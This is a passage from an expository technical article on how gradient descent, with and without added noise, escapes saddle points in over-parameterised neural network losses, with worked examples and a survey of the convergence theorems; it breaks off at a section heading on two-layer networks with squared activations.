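# Whether gradient descent escapes saddle points when training over-parameterised neural networks

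## Critical points, saddles and what over-parameterisation adds

A neural network is a function built from simple units, called neurons. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and known answers. The empirical loss averages this mismatch over the training examples, and the population loss averages it over the whole distribution from which the examples come. The loss is almost always a non-convex function of the weights, and its graph has several valleys, ridges and flat places.

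Training methods use the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient points in the direction of increasing loss, so gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of it, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples, so the estimate is noisy but correct on average. Noisy gradient descent deliberately adds small random perturbations. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, given by the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w).

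A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. If gradient descent or gradient flow reaches such a point, it stays there, even if the loss is lower nearby.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with this problem has one input, one hidden neuron that passes its signal on unchanged, and one output. With weights u and v it turns an input x into v·u·x. Take a single training example, input 1 with answer 1, and the loss is

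L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

The loss ½(uv − 1)² has gradient components (uv − 1)v and (uv − 1)u. Both are zero only when uv = 1, where the loss is zero, or when u = v = 0, where the loss is ½. The critical points are therefore a hyperbola of global minima, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative, and the origin between the branches.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, distinguish the two kinds because each gives the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Here the Hessian has rows (v², 2uv − 1) and (2uv − 1, u²). At the origin these are (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The eigenvector for +1 is (1, −1), and along u = t, v = −t the loss is ½(1 + t²)², which rises as t moves away from 0. The eigenvector for −1 is (1, 1), and along u = v = t the loss is ½(1 − t²)², which falls from ½ at the origin to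 0 at t = 1. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, which is a critical point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

At a global minimum the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss stays at its minimum. Such flat valleys are typical of over-parameterised networks.

Gradient flow on this loss keeps u² − v² constant, so it can reach the origin only from the line v = −u. From any starting point off that line, it ends on the hyperbola. A small push off the line starts the descent after a delay that depends on the size of the push.

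### Second-order critical points

A local minimum is a point with no lower loss in its immediate neighbourhood. There the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Any point that meets these two conditions is a second-order critical point, but it need not be a local minimum. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, gives the example x₁² + x₂³. Its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, yet the function falls as x₂ goes below zero, so the origin is a saddle without negative curvature. Networks have such saddles too. With three weights in a row, the loss ½(uvw − 1)² has a Hessian of zeros at the origin. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which these saddles appear once a network has more than one hidden layer.

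The theory focuses on second-order critical points rather than local minima because they are the strongest kind of point that can be checked efficiently. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, show that for polynomials of any degree, one can decide in polynomial time whether a given point is a second-order critical point, but deciding whether it is a local minimum is NP-hard from degree four upwards. The difficulty comes from directions of zero curvature, where higher derivatives determine whether the point is a minimum. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) concludes that worst-case guarantees therefore need a condition excluding such saddles.

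An algorithm that runs for finitely many steps only comes near a critical point, so the theorems use an approximate definition of stationarity. In *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) call a point ε-second-order stationary if the gradient has length at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian can change between points.

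The two-weight network shows why the curvature condition is needed. At u = v = 0.01 the gradient has length 0.014 and the loss is 0.4999, so a method that stopped at any gradient below 0.02 would stop there, having made almost no progress. Within distance 1 of the origin ρ is at most 3.5, so the curvature condition requires the smallest eigenvalue to be at least −0.26. The smallest eigenvalue at this point is −0.9997, so the point fails the condition.

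### The two-step recipe

A second-order critical point, or a local minimum, is spurious if its loss is above the global minimum. The recipe behind one family of training guarantees has two parts:

1. The landscape condition: the loss has no spurious second-order critical points.
2. The algorithmic guarantee: some method, usually noisy gradient descent, reaches a second-order critical point in polynomial time.

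An efficient saddle-escape guarantee and a suitable landscape condition together give a global minimum in polynomial time. The exact landscape condition holds if all local minima are global and all saddles are strict, as Jin and colleagues note. A proof about a real algorithm needs a version with margins. Ma's version requires thresholds ε₀ and τ₀ and a constant c such that every point with gradient length ε ≤ ε₀ and no Hessian eigenvalue below −τ₀ lies within distance ε^c of a global minimum. Many algorithms, including SGD, then come within δ of a global minimum in time polynomial in 1/δ, 1/τ₀ and the number of weights. Ma warns that "all local minima are global" is too weak on its own, because some functions with that property cannot be minimised efficiently.

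The two-weight loss meets the landscape condition because its only critical point off the hyperbola has a direction of curvature −1. However, it fails an older, stricter definition. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the strict-saddle property and proved a polynomial bound for noisy SGD, but it also required positive curvature in every direction at each local minimum. A loss with a valley of minima can't meet that requirement, because it is flat along the valley. For over-parameterised networks, the usable definition is the later one, which requires only that a point be close to some minimum.

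The argument depends on both parts. Plain gradient descent started at the origin of the two-weight network stays at loss ½, even though the landscape meets the argument's condition. The landscape condition can fail even with one variable. The function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has a second-order critical point near x = 0.96 with value about 0.29, and its global minimum is near x = −1.04 with value about −0.31. A method that reliably reaches second-order critical points may end at either.

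Neither part holds for non-convex functions in general. Ma points out that minimising even a degree-4 polynomial is NP-hard, so the landscape condition requires special structure in the problem. The University of Washington lecture slides *Non-convex Optimization Landscape* list several problems that satisfy it, such as matrix completion and two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, but note that most other non-linear networks have bad local minima.

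The algorithmic guarantee depends on smoothness, the required precision ε and, usually, randomness. Jin and colleagues prove that perturbed gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps, a number that grows only logarithmically with the number of weights, if fixed constants bound the Hessian and its rate of change. The two-weight loss has no such constants over the whole plane. Its curvature on the hyperbola is u² + v², and gradient descent with step size η is stable there only if |1 − ηλ| ≤ 1 for each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) includes this condition in its treatment of the same loss. The condition allows step sizes up to 1 at (1, 1), but only up to about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). Proofs therefore keep the weights in a bounded region or add a penalty on large weights.

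The most common activation, the function a neuron applies to its weighted input, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max{z, 0}. It has a kink at zero, so networks present a further obstacle: the empirical loss has no Hessian at some settings of the weights. Some theorems deal with this by smoothing the loss, which means averaging it over small Gaussian perturbations of the weights.

The computation required grows with 1/ε, so precision matters. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) proves that finding an approximate second-order critical point is PLS-hard even on the unit square. PLS is a class of local-search problems, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members. This does not contradict the bound of Jin and colleagues, because the hardness result concerns running time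 polynomial in the number of digits of ε. Machine learning rarely needs more than a few digits.

Kontogiannis and colleagues also use the double well (x² − 1)² to show why a deterministic method can get stuck. The function has a local maximum at x = 0, where its curvature is −4. A rule that always steps downhill moves left from points just left of x = 0 and right from points just right of it, so if the rule is continuous, it must stay put at x = 0. Random noise moves it off that point.

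### Two senses of over-parameterisation

Researchers use "over-parameterised" in two senses. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, mean that a network has more neurons than a good predictor needs. In their setting, a student network must reproduce labels generated by a fixed teacher network, and the student is over-parameterised if it has more neurons than the teacher. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, mean that a network has far more weights than training examples.

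Either kind of over-parameterisation can occur without the other. Suppose the networks have 10 inputs, one hidden layer and one output, so that each hidden neuron adds 11 weights, and the target is a teacher of width 50 (the width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer). A student of width 60 has 660 weights. Trained on 10,000 examples, it is over-parameterised relative to the teacher but not relative to the data. A student of width 40 has 440 weights, so when trained on 100 examples it is over-parameterised relative to the data but not relative to the teacher. The population loss is not defined by a finite set of examples, so only the comparison with the target makes sense there.

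Having more weights than examples can prevent saddle points. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs, one per example, with respect to the weights, and r the vector of the n errors. Up to a constant, the gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr. If the n rows of J are linearly independent, which requires at least n weights, then Jᵀr = 0 only when r = 0, so any critical point there is a global minimum. In the two-weight network, J is the single row (v, u), which is zero only at the origin, where the saddle is.

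Very wide networks can keep J well away from such failures because their weights hardly move during training. In this linearised regime, the network behaves like its first-order expansion around the starting weights, which is a kernel method with a fixed kernel, JJᵀ, called the neural tangent kernel. The two-weight network behaves similarly when started at u = 10, v = 0. Gradient flow ends near (10.0005, 0.1), and the expansion 10v matches the output almost perfectly throughout.

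These guarantees require very wide networks. Safran and colleagues cite a proof that kernel methods of this type cannot explain the learning of even one ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in the input dimension. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) bounds the training loss of deep networks with smooth activations under gradient flow with added noise, without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. However, the width must still grow at least roughly as the square of the number of examples, and the bound levels off above zero while the noise stays on.

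### How a split neuron opens a way down

Having more neurons than the target needs also helps, but by a different mechanism, which does not depend on the number of training examples. For example, adding a second hidden neuron to the two-weight network changes the loss to ½(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)². The Hessian at the origin then has eigenvalues −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the saddle has two independent downward directions instead of one. The more important effect of extra neurons is on spurious minima.

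Suppose a two-layer network with output Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where σ is a smooth activation, has stopped training at a local minimum with positive loss. If we replace one neuron, with input weights w and output weight a, by two copies that keep w and have output weights λ₀a and λ₁a, with λ₀ + λ₁ = 1, the wider network computes the same function. Its gradient is still zero, because the derivative for each copy's output weight equals the old one, and the derivative for its input weights is the old one multiplied by λ₀ or λ₁. Every such choice of λ₀ and λ₁ therefore gives a critical point, and these points form a line. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trace this observation to Fukumizu and Amari.

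Now move the copies apart, to w + ελ₁s and w − ελ₀s for some direction s. The first-order changes in the output cancel. What remains, for an example x with error r, is ½ε²λ₀λ₁·a·σ″(w·x)(s·x)², and summing error times change over the examples gives the change in the loss, to leading order:

½ε²λ₀λ₁ · sᵀHs, where H = a Σ r σ″(w·x) xxᵀ.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call H the inner Hessian of the neuron. The narrow network's Hessian also contains H, but moving a single neuron changes the output to first order, which adds a positive term that can outweigh negative curvature in H. Two copies of the neuron can move in opposite directions so that their first-order changes cancel, which removes the positive term.

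Ding and colleagues classify the outcomes for splits into any number of copies. For two copies they come to this:

| Eigenvalues of H | What the split points are |
|---|---|
| Some positive, some negative | Saddles for every choice of shares |
| All positive | Local minima if both shares are positive, otherwise saddles |
| All negative | Local minima if one share is positive and the other negative, otherwise saddles |

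Splitting a neuron at a saddle of the narrow network always gives saddles. In the exceptional case where a neuron's output on the training examples does not change when its weights change slightly, every split of a local minimum is again a local minimum. The recipe also has a problem at the ends of the segment, where one copy has share zero. The leading term above vanishes there, and when H has only positive eigenvalues the point is a saddle without negative curvature, hence a spurious second-order critical point.

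Splitting therefore weakens traps but does not always remove them. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden neurons and no biases (the constants normally added to each neuron's weighted input) on a regression task with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of random starts ended on a stable stretch of such a line. When they added biases, almost all the stable stretches disappeared. The classification covers only those critical points of the wide network that come from a narrower one. A wide network can have others, and a proof that no spurious second-order critical points remain must cover those too.

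## Leaving a saddle: gradient descent with and without noise

The algorithmic half of the recipe rests on theorems about smooth functions in general, not only network losses. The simplest case is a single strict saddle, such as the origin of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The gradient is (2x₁, −2x₂), so gradient descent with step size ¼ halves x₁ at every step and multiplies x₂ by 3/2. It takes 35 steps to reach x₂ = 1 from x₂ = 10⁻⁶, and 69 steps from x₂ = 10⁻¹². It fails to escape only if x₂ starts at exactly zero.

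If the curvature along the escaping direction is −γ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance in that direction by 1 + ηγ. A run at distance δ therefore needs about ln(1/δ)/(ηγ) steps to escape. This number grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, but roughly in proportion to 1/γ as the curvature weakens. In the example, a curvature ten times weaker would raise the number of steps from 35 to 284.

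Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, describe two ways to make escape from this saddle slow. One is to start inside a very thin band around the line x₂ = 0. The other is to start far away, on a long slope leading to the saddle, where each step moves x₁ forward by 1 and halves x₂. After R steps on the slope, x₂ has shrunk by a factor of 2^R, and the run then needs about 1.7R steps to undo the shrinkage. Du and colleagues call both examples unnatural, since nobody would start training in such places. The slope is still relevant because it shows that any contraction before a run reaches the saddle makes the escape take longer.

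### Random starting points

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that a random start is enough to avoid strict saddles in the limit. They assumed that f has continuous second derivatives and a gradient with Lipschitz constant L, so its curvature never exceeds L in size. If the step size α is below 1/L and the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

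The proof treats one step as a map, g(x) = x − α∇f(x), and has three parts.

1. The map is invertible. If g(x) = g(y), then x − y = α(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), and the right side has length at most αL‖x − y‖. Since αL < 1, this forces x = y. The inverse is also smooth.
2. Near the saddle, the derivative of g is I − α∇²f, which stretches the directions of negative curvature. The stable manifold theorem, a result about dynamical systems, then confines the points that stay near the saddle forever to a surface. Its dimension is the number of non-negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, which is less than the dimension of the whole space, so the surface has zero volume.
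3. A run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some number of steps, k. Its starting point therefore lies in the set that k applications of g carry onto the surface. Smooth invertible maps preserve zero volume, and so does a union over all k.

For x₁² − x₂², the starting points from which gradient descent converges to the saddle form the line x₂ = 0. Lee and colleagues also use ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent converges to this saddle from every starting point on the x-axis and from no others.

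The same argument covers countably many saddles, but the saddles of over-parameterised networks often form continuous families, like the lines of critical points that come from splitting a neuron. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that are not isolated, and to some functions whose gradient has no global Lipschitz constant. Neither version guarantees that a run converges. Lee and colleagues show that it does if, for example, it stays bounded and the function is analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series).

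None of this limits the number of steps gradient descent needs to leave the saddle. A starting point may be off the bad surface but so close to it that gradient descent spends a very long time near the saddle.

### A chain of saddles

With one saddle and an ordinary random start, long delays are unlikely, because x₂ would have to be exponentially small. With several saddles in a row, delays can grow at each one. Suppose that at the i-th saddle coordinate i grows by a factor of 3/2 per step, while every other coordinate halves its distance to its current resting place. If the first coordinate starts at 10⁻⁶ and the rest at 1, the run leaves the first saddle after 35 steps. By then the second coordinate has shrunk to 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and it takes 60 steps to regrow. The third has then been shrinking for 95 steps and needs 163 to recover, and the fourth needs 442. Getting past ten saddles takes about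 277,000 steps. If a small disturbance reset the growing coordinate to 10⁻⁶ on arrival at each saddle, every escape would take 35 steps, or 350 for all ten.

Du and colleagues calculate the general case, in which the function is Lx² along the shrinking directions and −γx² along the growing one. Each step multiplies the shrinking coordinates by 1 − 2ηL and the growing one by 1 + 2ηγ. If the run reaches a saddle after t steps, the coordinate along which it must escape has been multiplied by (1 − 2ηL)^t, and regrowing it takes at least (L/γ)t steps. The total elapsed time therefore grows by a factor of at least (L + γ)/γ per saddle.

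The theorem's construction joins quadratic pieces with splines, which are smooth polynomial connections. It then reflects the result in every coordinate, which puts the saddles in the interior of the domain and produces 2^d equally good minima, and extends the function to the whole space. If gradient descent starts uniformly at random in the cube [−1, 1]^d and uses any step size up to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, then with probability one it stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for e^Ω(d) steps. The construction has L = e and γ = 1, and gradient descent has not passed the last saddle after (e + 1)^(d−1) steps, which is about 136,000 steps for d = 10 and 69 billion for d = 20. On the same function, gradient descent with added noise gets near a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d. The function's size, curvature and rate of change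 of curvature are all at most polynomial in d, so it is not pathological. In simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, the time plain gradient descent spent at each successive saddle grew by a fixed factor, while the noisy version spent about the same time at each.

This can happen even with few weights. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, arranged n saddles like a staircase in the plane, so that the two coordinates take turns growing and shrinking. Plain gradient descent then needs on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ steps. In a simulation with nine saddles, it stopped permanently. The shrinking coordinate came so close to the centre line that rounding put it exactly on the line, and gradient descent got stuck at the next saddle. The guarantee of Lee and colleagues assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not apply here. Gradient descent with Gaussian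 noise of variance 0.1 in each coordinate reached the minimum. However, Zuo's function lacks second derivatives in some places, so the theorems on noisy descent do not apply to it and this success is only an observation.

Both constructions are worst cases. Du and colleagues note that functions with special structure may behave better, and that earlier work had shown that randomly started gradient descent stays away from all saddles when computing a matrix square root. Their minima also lie outside the region where gradient descent starts, and they leave open whether the exponential delay still occurs if a minimum lies inside it.

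### Adding noise

Ge and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that noise gives a polynomial bound. Their algorithm replaces the SGD update by w ← w − η(g + n), where g is the stochastic gradient and n is a random vector of length 1. They assume that the loss is bounded, its gradient and Hessian are Lipschitz, and the error of g is bounded. They also assume the older form of the strict-saddle property with margins, which requires positive curvature around each minimum.

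The proof works by tracking the loss. Where the gradient is large, one step lowers the loss by about η² on average. Near a saddle, the noise pushes the weights slightly in the escaping direction, and the loss falls by about η within about 1/η steps, which is again η² per step. The loss can fall only by a bounded amount, so after roughly 1/η² steps the weights must have come close to a local minimum, where the positive curvature keeps them. Their final distance from the minimum is about √η, up to logarithms. The number of steps also grows polynomially with the number of weights d, with a power of at least four. A guarantee for three-layer ReLU networks, treated later, builds on this theorem.

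With a million weights, a factor of d⁴ makes the bound useless. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, reduced it to a power of log d. They drop the strict-saddle assumption and aim for an ε-second-order critical point, which allows curvature down to −√(ρε). They assume a lower bound on the loss, a gradient with Lipschitz constant ℓ and a Hessian with Lipschitz constant ρ. Their algorithm works as follows:

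1. While the gradient is larger than a threshold of order ε, take ordinary gradient steps with a step size of order 1/ℓ.
2. When the gradient falls below the threshold, and there has been no recent noise, add a random vector drawn uniformly from a ball with a radius of order ε/ℓ.
3. Take about ℓ/√(ρε) further ordinary steps. If the loss has not fallen by about √(ε³/ρ), stop and return the point from before the noise.

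These estimates leave out logarithmic factors. An ordinary step with a gradient of length ε lowers the loss by about ε²/ℓ. A successful escape lowers it by √(ε³/ρ) over ℓ/√(ρε) steps, which is also ε²/ℓ per step. Starting from a loss Δ above the minimum, the algorithm therefore needs about ℓΔ/ε² steps, times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains d. Gradient descent needs ℓΔ/ε² steps to find a point with a small gradient, so also ruling out strict saddles multiplies the number of steps only by the logarithmic factor.

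*Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) gives a variant with explicit constants, which show how weak the dependence on d is. With ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 1%, one escape attempt lasts about 2,800 steps for a million weights and about 3,400 for a billion. This variant also checks the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian before an attempt.

The later version by Jin and colleagues (2019) adds Gaussian noise at every step, without testing the gradient first. It reaches an ε-second-order critical point at least once within about ℓΔ/ε² steps, and if it runs twice as long, about half the points it visits are of this kind. For perturbed SGD, which the same paper covers, the error in the stochastic gradient requires a smaller step size. This raises the number of steps to about 1/ε⁴, provided the gradient for each example is Lipschitz. At ε =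 0.01, that is 10⁸ steps instead of 10⁴, ignoring constants. Without the condition on single examples, the bound is d/ε⁴. The population loss of a ReLU network can fall into this case, because the gradient for one example jumps when its input crosses a kink, while averaging over inputs smooths out the jumps.

Jin and colleagues (2017) also show how to handle a loss whose curvature grows without limit, as it does in the two-weight network. They fit a matrix M of rank r by UUᵀ, with loss ½‖UUᵀ − M‖². Where ‖U‖² < Γ, the gradient has Lipschitz constant 8Γ and the Hessian 12√Γ, and they prove that noisy gradient descent stays in such a region. All local minima are global and all saddles are strict with explicit margins, so the method comes within ε of a global minimum from any start. From U = 0 it needs about rκ⁴ + κ log(1/ε) steps, up to logarithms in the first term, where κ is the ratio of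 the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M. The bound is higher if the starting weights are large. They suspect that the factor κ⁴ comes from their general-purpose analysis rather than the problem itself.

### Why few starting points stay stuck

The hard part of these proofs is showing that a small random push almost always works. On x₁² − x₂², the bad pushes form a thin band around x₂ = 0. A point that starts near the origin still has |x₂| < 1 after 50 steps only if its initial |x₂| is below 1.5⁻⁵⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. If the push is uniform in a disc of radius 0.001, this band covers about two millionths of the disc, and each further step narrows it by a third.

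For a general function, the Hessian changes from place to place, so the band bends and its shape is unknown. Jin and colleagues (2017) compare it to a thin pancake inside the ball of possible pushes. Replacing the band with a flat slab large enough to contain it would add powers of d to the bound on the number of steps. They avoid this by bounding only the band's thickness. The 2019 paper gives a short version of the argument, which compares two runs of gradient descent.

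It first shows that a run either lowers the loss or stays close to where it started. For gradient descent with step size η ≤ 1/ℓ, and any τ ≤ t,

‖x_τ − x₀‖ ≤ √(2ηt(f(x₀) − f(x_t))).

This holds because each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖², so gradient descent can move far only if the loss falls a lot.

Now take two starting points in the ball that differ only along e₁, the eigenvector of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue −γ, and suppose that neither run lowers the loss appreciably in T steps. Both runs then stay within a small distance S of the saddle. The difference D between them follows

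D_{t+1} = (I − ηH)D_t − ηΔ_tD_t,

where H is the Hessian at the saddle and Δ_t is the change in the Hessian between the saddle and the two runs, which is at most ρS in size. The term with H multiplies the difference by 1 + ηγ at each step. Jin and colleagues choose S and T so that the accumulated effect of Δ_t is at most half of this growth. After T steps the runs would be further apart than two runs confined to distance S of the saddle can be, so at least one of them must have escaped.

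So on any line parallel to e₁, the stuck points fit into an interval of length ω. A slab of thickness ω takes up at most about ω√d/r of the volume of a ball of radius r. The factor √d appears because a random vector of length r in d dimensions typically has a component of only about r/√d along any one direction. Since D grows exponentially, ω shrinks exponentially with the waiting time, and adding a multiple of log d to the waiting time cancels the √d.

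The weakest negative curvature that the theorem covers determines the waiting time. With ℓ = ρ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, that curvature is −0.01, so the distance between the runs grows by 1% per step and doubles about every 70 steps.

### Using the Hessian directly

Near a saddle, gradient descent repeatedly applies the matrix I − ηH to the displacement. This is the power method, which finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, here the direction of most negative curvature. Methods that use second derivatives can find this direction without waiting for gradient descent to amplify it.

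At each step, cubic regularisation minimises the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss plus a penalty (M/6)‖y‖³ on the length of the step y. At the origin of x₁² − x₂², where gradient descent does not move, the best step has y₂ = ±4/M, so with M = 4 the method moves a distance of 1 from the saddle in one step. Trust-region methods minimise the same expansion inside a ball. Hessian-vector methods avoid forming the Hessian by computing only products Hv, each of which takes roughly as much computation as a gradient.

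The surveys of earlier work in the 2017 and 2019 papers give the following rates, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Derivatives used | Steps | Steps at ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed gradient descent | Gradient | ε⁻² | 10⁸ |
| Perturbed gradient descent with Nesterov acceleration (a form of momentum) | Gradient | ε⁻¹·⁷⁵ | 10⁷ |
| Fastest Hessian-vector methods | Gradient and products Hv | ε⁻¹·⁷⁵ | 10⁷ |
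| Cubic regularisation, trust region | Gradient and full Hessian | ε⁻¹·⁵ | 10⁶ |

Using the full Hessian reduces the number of steps by a factor of 100 at this precision. For a network with a million weights, however, the Hessian has 10¹² entries, and a step that takes d³ operations needs 10¹² times as much computation as one that takes d. The Hessian-vector methods avoid this computation, but Jin and colleagues (2019) note that their nested loops and extra settings have kept them out of practical use. Methods that use only gradients also have little room to improve. A known lower bound for deterministic gradient methods is ε^(−12/7), and 12/7 is about 1.71, close to the 1.75 in the table. This bound does not apply to randomised methods, which include most algorithms for escaping saddles.

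Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, propose a deterministic way to escape saddles, which adds to the loss a smooth penalty on negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. At a typical strict saddle the gradient of the loss is zero but the gradient of the penalty is not, so gradient descent on the modified loss does not stop there. Each step takes on the order of d³ operations, or d² with an iterative eigenvalue method. The argument assumes that the smallest eigenvalue has a non-zero gradient at every strict saddle, which Mudrik and colleagues describe as generic. Symmetries in network losses break this assumption. For example, the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² has a saddle at the origin and does not change when u and v both change sign. The penalty has the same symmetry, and any smooth function with this symmetry has zero gradient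 at the origin. The modified loss therefore still has a critical point at the saddle, and the method gives no direction of escape there.

*Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton* (2026) keeps the random push and speeds up the escape that follows. It treats a network as a distribution of neurons and rescales the gradient by (K² + βI)^(−1/2), where K is the curvature operator and β is a small constant. This divides the gradient along each direction by roughly the size of the curvature there. Movement along a weakly curved escape direction then grows about as fast as movement along a strongly curved one, as long as β is small compared with the square of the weaker curvature.

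Noise also has a practical advantage when many machines train together, because each machine can generate its own noise, while sharing Hessians would take a lot of communication. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025) analyses a setting in which each machine holds its own copy of the weights and part of the loss, and averages its copy with those of its neighbours. The noise also drives the copies apart, so the proof has to bound their disagreement as well as show that they escape the saddle. The copies end within a distance of order √α of a local minimum, where α is the step size.

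### When the gradient noise vanishes

SGD's 1/ε⁴ rate comes from gradient noise that does not shrink with the true gradient. SGD may do better on an over-parameterised network that can fit every training example exactly, because at a perfect fit every example has zero gradient and the noise disappears. *Escaping Saddle-Points Faster under Interpolation-like Conditions* (Roy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case under the strong growth condition, which requires that, for some constant c, the mean squared length of the stochastic gradient is at most c times the squared length of the true gradient at every setting of the weights. For a mini-batch of n examples, the variance of the gradient is then at most (c − 1)‖∇f‖²/n.

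Under this condition, SGD with added Gaussian noise needs about 1/ε² steps, the same as with exact gradients. Where the gradient is large, the error in its estimate is a fixed fraction of its size, and a mini-batch of modest size makes that fraction small. Near a saddle the error is also small, so it does not mask the small gradient component along the escaping direction. The time for one escape falls from about ε^(−2.5) to ε^(−0.5). Cubic regularisation with stochastic gradients and Hessians improves from ε^(−3.5) to ε^(−2.5), but does not reach the ε^(−1.5) of the exact method, because the condition does not restrict the noise in the Hessian.

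The condition is stronger than the ability to fit the data, because it requires every example's gradient to vanish at every critical point, including saddles. For example, a linear network with two hidden neurons can exactly fit the map (x₁, x₂) → (2x₁, x₂) on the examples (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the first neuron already produces 2x₁ and all weights of the second are zero, the network is at a strict saddle, since giving the second neuron suitable small nonzero weights lowers the loss. The two examples' gradients cancel there, but each has length √2, so no constant c satisfies the condition.

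The same network shows why Ge and colleagues require noise in every direction. If the second neuron's input and output weights both start at zero, its gradient is zero on every example, so SGD without added noise updates only the first neuron. A later section reviews the evidence on how much SGD's natural noise helps in real training.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Noisy gradient descent reaches an approximate second-order critical point, which may be spurious. On the tilted double well (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, a run that settles in the shallower well would have to climb about 0.7 in loss to escape, and the noise in these theorems is far too weak for that. Jin and colleagues (2019) compare perturbed gradient descent with Langevin dynamics, a sampling method whose much stronger noise can carry a run from one well to another. At the noise level of perturbed gradient descent, exploring the whole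 landscape takes a number of steps exponential in d in the worst case.

The number of steps also depends on how sharply the loss curves downward at its saddles. If every strict saddle has downward curvature of at least γ, telling a saddle from a minimum requires a precision of about γ²/ρ, and the bound on the number of steps grows as the inverse square of that precision. Halving γ can therefore multiply the bound by 16. A proof that all saddles are strict gives a polynomial training time only if γ is not exponentially small in the size of the problem.

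The guarantee does not cover saddles without negative curvature. The three-weight loss ½(uvw − 1)² has such a saddle at the origin, where the Hessian is zero. The origin passes the test for every ε, although the loss there is ½. Noise does move the weights away, but slowly. Near the origin the loss is about ½ − uvw, so a displacement of size r grows at a rate of about r² instead of r, and leaving takes a time of order 1/r instead of ln(1/r). With ε = 10⁻⁴ and ℓ = ρ = 1, the push is about 10⁻⁴ long. Leaving would then take on the order of 10,000 steps, but the algorithm of Jin and colleagues (2017) waits only on the order of 100, so it would return the origin as its answer.

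The third derivatives at this saddle show a way down, and Jin and colleagues (2019) cite a polynomial-time algorithm that uses them. It is not known whether a simple variant of gradient descent can do the same. With four weights in a row, only the fourth derivatives show a way down, and finding a point that meets all the conditions for a minimum up to fourth order or any higher order is NP-hard in general.

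## Two-layer networks with squared activations

Noisy gradient descent can get stuck at saddle points without negative curvature. A two-layer network with squared activations has no such saddle points once it is wide enough, and it has no spurious local minima either. Noisy gradient descent can therefore escape the saddle points and reach a global minimum, although squared activations are rare in practice.

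The network has d inputs and k hidden neurons. Neuron j multiplies the input x by its weight vector wⱼ and squares the result, and the output is the sum f(x) = Σⱼ(wⱼ·x)². If W is the k × d matrix with rows wⱼ, then f(x) = xᵀMx with M = WᵀW. On n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) the empirical loss is

L(W) = F(M) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (xᵢᵀMxᵢ − yᵢ)².

F is convex in M, because each term is the square of a linear function of M. L is not convex in W. For example, W and −W give the same network, but their midpoint is W = 0, where the output is zero.

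The matrix M is positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. If k ≥ d, every positive semidefinite matrix has the form WᵀW, so training is equivalent to solving a convex problem in M. However, gradient descent updates W rather than M, and the change of variables creates new critical points, such as W = 0.

### The proof for width at least d

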